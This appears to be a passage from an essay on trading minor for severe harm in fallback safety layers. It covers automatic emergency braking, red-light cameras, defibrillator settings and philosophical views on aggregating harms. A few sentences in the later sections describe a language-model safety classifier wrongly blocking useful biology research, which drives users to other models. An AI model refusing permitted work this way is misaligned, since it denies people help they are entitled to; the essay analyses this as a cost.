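Engineers can also feed recorded drives to the trigger and compare the result with what originally happened. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test of a learned braking trigger at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. The test used 2,000 accidents and 6,000 safe scenes that might wrongly set off the trigger. In each replay, the car followed the recording until the trigger fired, and then a simulator calculated its braking.

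The car earned full safety marks for avoiding a collision and partial marks for slowing down before one. Its comfort score fell as it lost a larger share of its speed to needless braking.

| Trigger | Safety score | Comfort score |
|---|---|---|
| Li Auto's existing rules | 47.5 | 96.2 |
| Learned trigger, standard training method | 62.4 | 81.7 |
| Learned trigger, improved training method | 67.8 | 97.7 |

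The standard method would have looked like a clear success if the team had measured only safety. But even two scores leave out some detail. A comfort score of 97.7 could mean that the car stopped completely in about 140 of the 6,000 safe scenes, or that it slowed by 5% in nearly half of them. Full stops are much more dangerous for the cars behind.

Replay can't measure that danger, because the other road users repeat their recorded movements and don't react to the braking. Replay is also less reliable after a hardware change, since a new camera or a different mounting position would have recorded different data.

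It can also be hard to decide whether an activation was justified. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) points out that the driver in the recording may have intervened. If she braked and there was no crash, an engineer has to estimate whether there would have been one if she hadn't braked. The paper suggests combining an objective classification method with human judgment.

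In *shadow mode*, the trigger runs in real traffic but doesn't control the brakes. Li Auto's cars drove their first 10 million km this way. Experts reviewed every activation, and a second check confirmed each result. They found more than 100 justified activations for every false one.

This ratio doesn't give the number of false activations per kilometre. Over ten million km, 1,000 justified activations and 10 false ones would mean one false activation per million km, while 100,000 and 1,000 would mean one per 10,000 km. That distance is enough to measure a rate of one false activation per 100,000 km with about 20% precision, because it would produce about 100 false activations, roughly the number that Kalra and Paddock's formula requires.

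Shadow mode also can't test the maneuver or handback, because the car never brakes, and a review of activations alone leaves out missed hazards.

Li Auto then turned the braking on for more than a billion kilometres. Cars drove 35% further per accident than with the rules alone, which means about 26% fewer accidents per kilometre. This is good evidence of an overall benefit, but Li Auto didn't publish the number of accidents. The figure covers accidents of all kinds, so it doesn't show how many involved a missed activation or a needless stop.

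Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce test driving, including replay and scenario tests, and concluded that none could fully replace it.

### What to record and when to act

After release, engineers need enough data to repeat the five measurements. For each activation, the system should store:

- the software version, location, weather and several seconds of sensor data from before and after
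- the trigger's score, its threshold and the reason it fired
- the action that the policy proposed and the one that the fallback carried out
- the distance and speed of any vehicle behind
- the final state, the time of handback and what happened in the next minute.

The operator also needs the distance driven in each condition, since 20 activations in fog could be many or few. To find missed hazards, the operator should keep a random sample of uneventful driving and every case where the score came close to the threshold.

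These records can reveal new triggering conditions. Lathi and Dingli describe a truck that slows too much when dust from a construction site blows across the road. Engineers add the dust cloud to the safety analysis and the simulation tests, so later versions of the software have to handle it.

A few extra activations may just be chance. A fleet exactly at the limit of one false activation per 100,000 km should expect 10 in a million km. It would see 15 or more about 8% of the time, but 20 or more only about 0.3%. Twenty is therefore a good reason to investigate, and the details of the activations determine what to change.

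| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Too many false activations, with scores just above the threshold | Replay stored drives with a higher threshold, and raise it if this would miss few real hazards |
| False activations with one common cause, such as dust | Fix the detector and keep the threshold |
| Missed hazards with scores just below the threshold | Lower the threshold if a replay shows an acceptable number of extra false activations |
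| Missed hazards with scores near zero | Fix the detector, and keep the vehicle out of those conditions until then |
| Correct activations followed by a failed or harmful maneuver | Change the maneuver or the conditions in which the vehicle uses it |
| Activations that do more harm overall than the policy would have done alone | Withdraw the layer, and stop the service if the policy isn't safe enough without it |

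Engineers should write down the limits for these decisions before release, when they have less reason to explain away a bad result. They should also run a new test whenever they change a threshold. In shadow mode, 1,000 cars driving 300 km each can cover 300,000 km in a day, but the test should run longer to include different weather and traffic.

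## Judging whether more minor harm for less severe harm is a sound trade

Good tests might tell a designer that a fallback layer adds 5,000 needless stops for each death it prevents, but she still has to decide whether to accept that exchange. The usual argument for accepting it has four premises:

1. She can put all the harms on one scale.
2. She knows how often each harm happens with and without the layer.
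3. The layer prevents the severe harm when it acts.
4. The design with the lower expected total of harm is better.

Suppose the layer prevents n_s severe harms of weight w_s and adds n_m minor harms of weight w_m. The total falls if

n_s · w_s > n_m · w_m, or equivalently w_s/w_m > n_m/n_s.

In the example, the layer is worth installing if a death is more than 5,000 times as bad as a needless stop. Almost everyone would agree that it is, so she should install it. The threshold rule for triggers uses the same comparison, as did the SafetyNet team's decision to accept more timid driving in return for fewer collisions.

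A designer who accepts 5,000 stops per death prevented but refuses 50 million has set a rough ratio between the two harms, whether or not she writes it down. This is true even if, like some people, she rejects a single scale because she thinks a life can't be measured against lesser harms. Alastair Norcross argues in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that calling a death and many headaches incomparable would not settle what to do. If neither outcome is better, it is hard to see why one choice would be forbidden and the other allowed.

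The premises about rates and whether the fallback works are factual claims. Researchers have measured similar trades for red-light cameras and implanted defibrillators, and in both cases the results surprised people who had thought the benefit was obvious.

### Red-light cameras

A red-light camera photographs cars that cross an intersection on red, and their owners are fined. The camera makes drivers stop more readily, as a car with a wide safety margin does, although it isn't a fallback layer. It should therefore reduce side-on crashes in the intersection and increase rear-end crashes on the approach.

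The Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Evaluation of Red-Light Cameras* (2005) covers 132 intersections in seven US cities and counties. Intersections often get cameras after an unusually bad year and would have improved anyway, an effect called *regression to the mean*. To correct for this, the researchers used the records of similar intersections to estimate how many crashes to expect without cameras.

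| Type of crash | Expected without cameras | Recorded with cameras | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-angle, all | 1,542 | 1,163 | −379 |
| Right-angle, definite injury | 351 | 296 | −55 |
| Rear-end, all | 2,521 | 2,896 | +375 |
| Rear-end, definite injury | 131 | 163 | +32 |

The total number of these two types of crashes hardly changed, but the cameras were beneficial overall because right-angle crashes are more severe than rear-end crashes. The researchers valued a right-angle crash with injuries at about $64,000 and a rear-end crash with injuries at about $54,000, and estimated a net benefit of $39,000 to $50,000 per intersection per year.

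They also had trouble with the low end of their scale. Rear-end crashes that police had recorded as causing only "possible" injury cost more than those with evident injury, probably because many of the victims had whiplash, which can be expensive to treat. The team therefore gave all injury crashes of the same type a single average cost. A company that classifies the harm from needless braking at the roadside could also underrate injuries such as whiplash.

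Gallagher and Fisher (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence when there are Offsetting Risks*, dispute the benefit. They studied Houston, where voters narrowly banned the cameras in November 2010 and the city switched them off at 66 intersections. The vote ended the whole program at once, so officials did not choose which intersections lost their cameras. Compared with similar Houston intersections that never had cameras, right-angle crashes rose by 26% and all other crashes fell by 18%. Right-angle crashes were about a third of the total, so the net change was roughly

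(1/3 × 26%) − (2/3 × 18%) ≈ −3%,

which is too small to distinguish from zero. Injuries did not rise either. After adding the cost of extra waiting at red lights, Gallagher and Fisher concluded that the program had probably left the city worse off.

Their result depends partly on the comparison group. When they used camera intersections in Dallas instead, right-angle crashes in Houston hardly changed after the ban. When they chose the Houston intersections by their crash records from before the program, the two effects shrank to +10% and −9%, and neither was statistically significant. *Report on the Effects of Houston-area Red Light Monitoring Cameras*, an earlier study by Loftis, Ksiazkiewicz and Stein, found that collisions fell by almost 30% at intersections with a single camera.

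Gallagher and Fisher's criticism of studies that ignore regression to the mean is strong, but the federal team corrected for it. The two studies may describe different places. The federal researchers found the largest benefits at intersections with many right-angle crashes and few rear-end ones. Gallagher similarly told Morel (2020), in *You don't have to put on the red-light cameras*, that cameras could work at intersections that have many side-on crashes year after year. By the same logic, a wide braking margin may be worthwhile on a street full of pedestrians but harmful on a highway with dense traffic.

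In general, though, Gallagher would rather rebuild intersections, for example as roundabouts. A designer who asks only whether to accept more rear-end crashes for fewer side-on ones can overlook an option that reduces both.

Regression to the mean can also mislead operators of fallback layers. If a company widens its safety margin after a month with three serious crashes, the next month will probably be better even if the change does nothing. Using the new margin in a randomly chosen half of the fleet would give a much fairer comparison.

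### Implanted defibrillators

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator is a device in a patient's chest that monitors the heartbeat. If the heart races dangerously, the device sends either a burst of weak electrical pulses (pacing) or a strong shock. It closely resembles a fallback layer because it has a trigger and a fixed response.

Doctors used to set implantable defibrillators to fire early. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* explains that doctors knew this caused more needless shocks but thought rapid treatment was necessary to prevent sudden death. They accepted more of a painful but apparently minor harm to prevent a fatal one.

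The MADIT-RIT trial, published in 2012, tested this assumption by randomly assigning 1,500 patients to one of three settings. The conventional setting treated heart rates of 170 beats per minute or more after a delay of at most 2.5 seconds. The high-rate setting treated only rates of 200 or more, and the delayed setting waited 60 seconds before treating rates just above 170.

Over an average of 1.4 years, the high-rate setting reduced the rate of first needless treatments by 79% and the rate of death by 55% compared with the conventional setting. The delayed setting reduced needless treatments by 76% and seemed to reduce deaths too, though the evidence for that was weaker. Only 71 patients died in the trial, so the true reduction in deaths from the high-rate setting could be from about 15% to 76%.

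The less eager trigger reduced both the minor harm and the severe one, so the extra minor harm under the conventional trigger did not bring the reduction in severe harm that was meant to justify it. The reason is less clear. In *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator programming*, Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues (2014) analyzed the same patients and found that those who had received needless treatment were 2.6 times as likely to die, while those who had received only justified pacing had no higher risk.

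But sicker patients may be more likely both to set off the trigger by mistake and to die. *Impact of Shocks on Mortality in Patients with Ischemic or Dilated Cardiomyopathy*, a study of 561 patients, found no link between needless shocks and death. The review *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* describes research in which shocks caused by a broken wire did not worsen patients' prospects, which suggests that underlying illness explains part of the link. Illness is much less likely to explain the difference between MADIT-RIT's groups, because patients were assigned to settings at random. The trial does not show whether shocks, pacing or something else caused the harm.

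Some treatments that doctors would have counted as successes may also have been unnecessary. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* notes that some dangerous-looking rhythms stop by themselves. Engineers can inflate a fallback layer's record in the same way by counting every justified activation as a prevented crash, because the learned policy might have braked a moment later.

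In an editorial quoted in *AHA*, Stuart's news report on the trial, the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff advised doctors to wait for "certainty of detection" before treating, though he accepted that this would miss some important arrhythmias. Carmakers can't simply copy his advice, because a heart may recover during a 60-second wait, but a car that waits even one second may hit the pedestrian.

They can copy the trial's method of counting deaths from any cause in every group. If one in 20,000 needless stops kills somebody, the 5,000 stops in the opening example add 0.25 deaths for each death the layer prevents. If one in 4,000 does, they add 1.25 deaths, and the layer causes more deaths than it prevents. A company that records needless stops only as "discomfort" could not tell these cases apart.

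### Whether small harms add up

Even a designer who has all the facts right may be wrong to choose the option with the lowest total harm. Suppose a robotaxi company in a city of one million people considers a more sensitive fallback trigger. The table shows the trigger's yearly effects, using invented numbers and weights.

| Effect | Number | Weight of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 2 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
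| Needless stops added | 1,500,000 | 1 | 1,500,000 |
| Neck injuries added, healing within weeks | 40 | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| Permanent spinal injuries added | 3 | 300,000 | 900,000 |

The trigger adds 2,440,000 units of harm and prevents 2,000,000. Someone who adds up all the harms would reject it, mostly because of the needless stops.

Many people find it shocking that enough jolts and delays could outweigh two lives. Norcross defends this kind of result with a chain of comparisons. One death is better than a great many mutilations, and at the other end of the chain, many sprained ankles are better than an even larger number of mild headaches. If each step is right and "better than" carries over from step to step, one death is better than some enormous number of headaches. A critic who rejects this conclusion must either find a harm that no number of slightly lesser harms could outweigh or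 deny that "better than" carries over.

He also argues that most people already accept such trades. A national speed limit of 50 mph (80 km/h) would almost certainly save many American lives, and its main drawback would be inconvenience, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose it. A later paper, *Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998), argues from risk. One death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, since about five of them would die. If it is also better for them to run that risk than for each to have a day-long headache, then one death is better than five million headaches.

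One could reply that causing harm is worse than allowing it. A layer that brakes needlessly causes a rear-end crash, while a company that leaves the layer out might seem only to allow a pedestrian's death. Norcross answers that even if causing harm is worse, it can't be infinitely worse, so a large enough benefit could still justify causing harm. The distinction is also weak here because the company's own car hits the pedestrian.

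T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) contains the best-known example used to argue against adding up small harms. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, where equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. His injury won't get worse if the rescuers wait an hour for the match to end. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him immediately, however many people are watching.

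As a *contractualist*, Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Only individuals can object to a principle, each on their own behalf. No single viewer's disappointment compares with Jones's pain, and the disappointments of a million viewers cannot be combined into a stronger objection.

Comparing individuals in this way favors the robotaxi trigger. The person with the most at stake would die without it, while the worst harm it causes anyone is a permanent spinal injury. Refusing to add up small harms therefore makes a fallback layer easier to justify, because the layer causes small harms to prevent a grave one. A strict version of this view would approve the trigger even if it caused 100 million needless stops. It would also approve the trigger if it caused 50 spinal injuries, which is hard to accept.

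Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, defends a middle view. On this view, a person has a stronger claim the more she stands to gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim on the other side, and the right choice satisfies the greatest total of the claims that count. Voorhoeve lists Scanlon among those who have supported something similar.

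To decide which claims count, Voorhoeve imagines a person choosing between avoiding her own harm and saving a stranger from a greater one. She may care more about herself, within moral limits. It would be permissible for her to let the stranger die to avoid becoming paraplegic, but not to avoid a headache. So paraplegia counts against death, but headaches don't, no matter how many there are.

On this view, the needless stops don't count, and the neck injuries probably don't either. The three spinal injuries still count, but they total 900,000 against 2,000,000, so the trigger is justified. It would not be justified if it caused seven spinal injuries, which would total 2,100,000.

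Many people's judgments fit this pattern. In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, 64% said that preventing enough cases of paraplegia could take priority over saving a life but that preventing headaches never could. Only 4% agreed with Norcross that both could. Voorhoeve cautions that the sample is not representative, even of philosophers.

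Critics object that, on this view, the ranking of two designs can change when a third becomes available, because neck injuries count against a broken arm but not against a death. This could be a problem for an engineer who compares triggers two at a time, so she should compare all the realistic designs together. Voorhoeve limits his discussion to choices whose outcomes are certain, whereas a fallback layer mostly changes people's risks.

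Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a risk *ex ante*, by what a policy offers each person before anyone knows who will be harmed, or *ex post*, by what actually happens to people. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, would judge it ex ante. He compares two vaccines. One gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete protection, but the child dies if it fails. The other saves every child but leaves each with a permanent limp. Frick thinks the first can be preferable because the gamble is better for each child, even though some children will certainly die.

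If the million residents share all the robotaxi risks equally, the trigger prevents 2 units of expected harm for each of them and adds 2.44. Nobody has a reason to want it, so it fails under Frick's approach, as it does when the harms are simply added up. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (James 2012) describes this overlap as half of a dilemma. Judging risks beforehand seems to turn into ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but judging outcomes afterwards seems to forbid most public policies, because almost all of them harm someone.

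For a trigger that affects everybody equally, there is no strong reason to avoid that second result. 

### When the harm falls on other people

A heart patient with a defibrillator receives both its needless shocks and its protection. She can discuss the setting with her doctor and ask for a different one. If the trade is good for her and she agrees to it, there is little reason to object.

A fallback layer often harms people other than those it protects. The driver behind a robotaxi did not choose its braking margin, and a patient in a blocked ambulance gains nothing from the car's caution. During the San Francisco blackout, stopped cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes, which is a serious harm if the patient is having a stroke. Biologists lose answers from a language model because a classifier can misclassify useful research as harmful, while the protection benefits the whole public.

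Splitting the protection and the added harm unequally can change whether the robotaxi trigger is a sound trade. Suppose that 200,000 residents only walk and get all the protection, while the other 800,000 ride or drive and bear all the added harm. Each walker avoids 2,000,000/200,000 = 10 units of expected harm, and each of the others bears 2,440,000/800,000 = 3.05. The trigger is now favored under Frick's approach, because a walker has the strongest individual claim. It still fails under simple addition, because the total harm added is still greater than the total avoided.

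If 800,000 passengers instead get the protection and 200,000 walkers and cyclists bear the harm, each passenger gains 2.5 units and each walker or cyclist loses 12.2. The trigger is then unacceptable under both methods.

Companies sometimes answer that everyone benefits from safer cars in the long run. Norcross considers the same reply about speed limits and points out that some victims of fast traffic never use the faster roads, and that many are children who had no say. He wants to show that we accept such trades anyway, but the facts he cites also show that the appeal to consent is weak.

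Compensation can repair part of the unfairness. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that judging risks only beforehand can't explain why the eventual victims are owed compensation. On this view, if the risk was fair to the driver behind, it is unclear what she can complain about once she is injured. Most people think she is owed something, which is a good reason to look at outcomes as well as risks. A company could pay for the injuries its needless stops cause without making each victim prove that the braking was a mistake. This would also give it a financial reason to reduce those injuries.

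### Positive risk balance and Koopman's objection

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving addressed such trades in 2017. It held that regulators should license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human drivers cause, which it called a positive balance of risks. It allowed general programming that reduces the number of injuries, but it prohibited offsetting one victim against another in an unavoidable accident. It also held that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

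Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who criticized Waymo's handling of the blackout, objects that risk can shift unfairly from one group to another even when the average improves. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 7 car occupants and 3 pedestrians a year, and automated cars would kill 1 occupant and 5 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 10 to 6, but pedestrians, who may never ride in the cars, would be worse off.

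Defenders of a positive balance can reply that refusing these cars would mean four more deaths a year, and that the occupants who would die have claims just as strong as the pedestrians'. Voorhoeve's view supports them, because when every claim is a claim to life, it favors saving the larger number. The German commission also never treated a positive balance as sufficient, since its other rules limit what a company may do to achieve it.

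The first reply assumes that the city must accept the cars as they are or do without them. Usually the company has other options, such as making the cars drive more slowly near crosswalks. That might add a minute to each trip and save several pedestrians, and saving a life matters far more than avoiding a minute's delay. Koopman's objection is therefore a better argument for fixing the imbalance than for banning cars that would save lives overall.

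Regulators would also need to detect the shift. If the true rate is still 3 pedestrian deaths a year, chance alone will produce 5 or more in about 18% of years. Injuries and near misses are more common, so regulators can detect a shift sooner by tracking them. A company that makes its cars brake more readily should count injuries and near misses separately for pedestrians, passengers, drivers behind and motorcyclists, who have no bodywork to protect them if they hit the car in front.

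### Indirect costs

Comparing only crashes leaves out how people respond to the fallback. They may turn it off, as pilots do with a ground-collision system that keeps interfering.

A wider margin can lose its benefit if even a small share of drivers respond to false alarms by turning the system off. Suppose a braking system prevents 10 serious crashes a year, and a wider margin would prevent 11. If the extra false alarms lead 15% of drivers to turn the system off, it prevents only 11 × 0.85 = 9.35 crashes. The wider margin is worse overall once more than about 9% of drivers turn the system off, even if the false alarms themselves do no harm.

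People can also avoid the system and take the danger elsewhere. Gallagher and Fisher estimated that traffic at Houston's camera intersections rose by 0% to 18% after the cameras were turned off, possibly because some drivers had been avoiding them, but none of the estimates was statistically significant. Similarly, a user whose harmless requests keep triggering a classifier may switch to a model with weaker safeguards. If attackers also switch, the developer's count of blocked requests overstates the harm prevented.

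The harm from lost trust is harder to measure, for instance when programmers suspect that a developer has secretly weakened a model's answers. The developer can estimate some of this harm from complaints, cancellations and the time users spend on workarounds.

The fallback also creates hazards, such as a car stopped in a fast lane or a database left half migrated. The comparison should include the full harm from these hazards, even if each began as a harmless false activation.

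### A checklist for the trade

The trade is defensible if the designer can show all of the following:

1. **The severe harm falls.** A controlled comparison shows this, preferably with random assignment, and the improvement is not just a return to normal after a bad period.
2. **The minor harm is minor.** Somebody has followed up needless activations for long enough to find delayed injuries and deaths.
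3. **The result is robust.** The layer still comes out ahead if the minor harms are twice as bad as expected.
4. **No better option is available.** The designer has looked for a change that reduces both harms, such as a better detector or a lower speed.
5. **The burden is fair.** No group faces a higher risk of grave harm just to make others safer or more comfortable, and people who are injured receive compensation.
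6. **The people affected know.** They can see when the fallback acts, report mistakes and, where it is safe, apply for a different setting.
7. **The sum is complete.** It includes people who disable or avoid the system, lost trust, and hazards that the fallback creates.
8. **The decision is temporary.** A named person reviews it on a fixed date and has the authority to change the trigger or withdraw the layer.

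The invented robotaxi trigger fails the third test because its added harms exceed the harm it prevents. A better detector that halved the needless stops would reduce the added harm to 1,690,000 units, below the 2,000,000 it prevents. But if the stops and neck injuries were twice as bad as expected, the total would rise to 2,480,000. Halving the stops again would bring that total down to 1,730,000, enough for the trigger to pass. The company would still have to show who suffers the three spinal injuries, and whether a longer following distance or gentler braking could prevent them.
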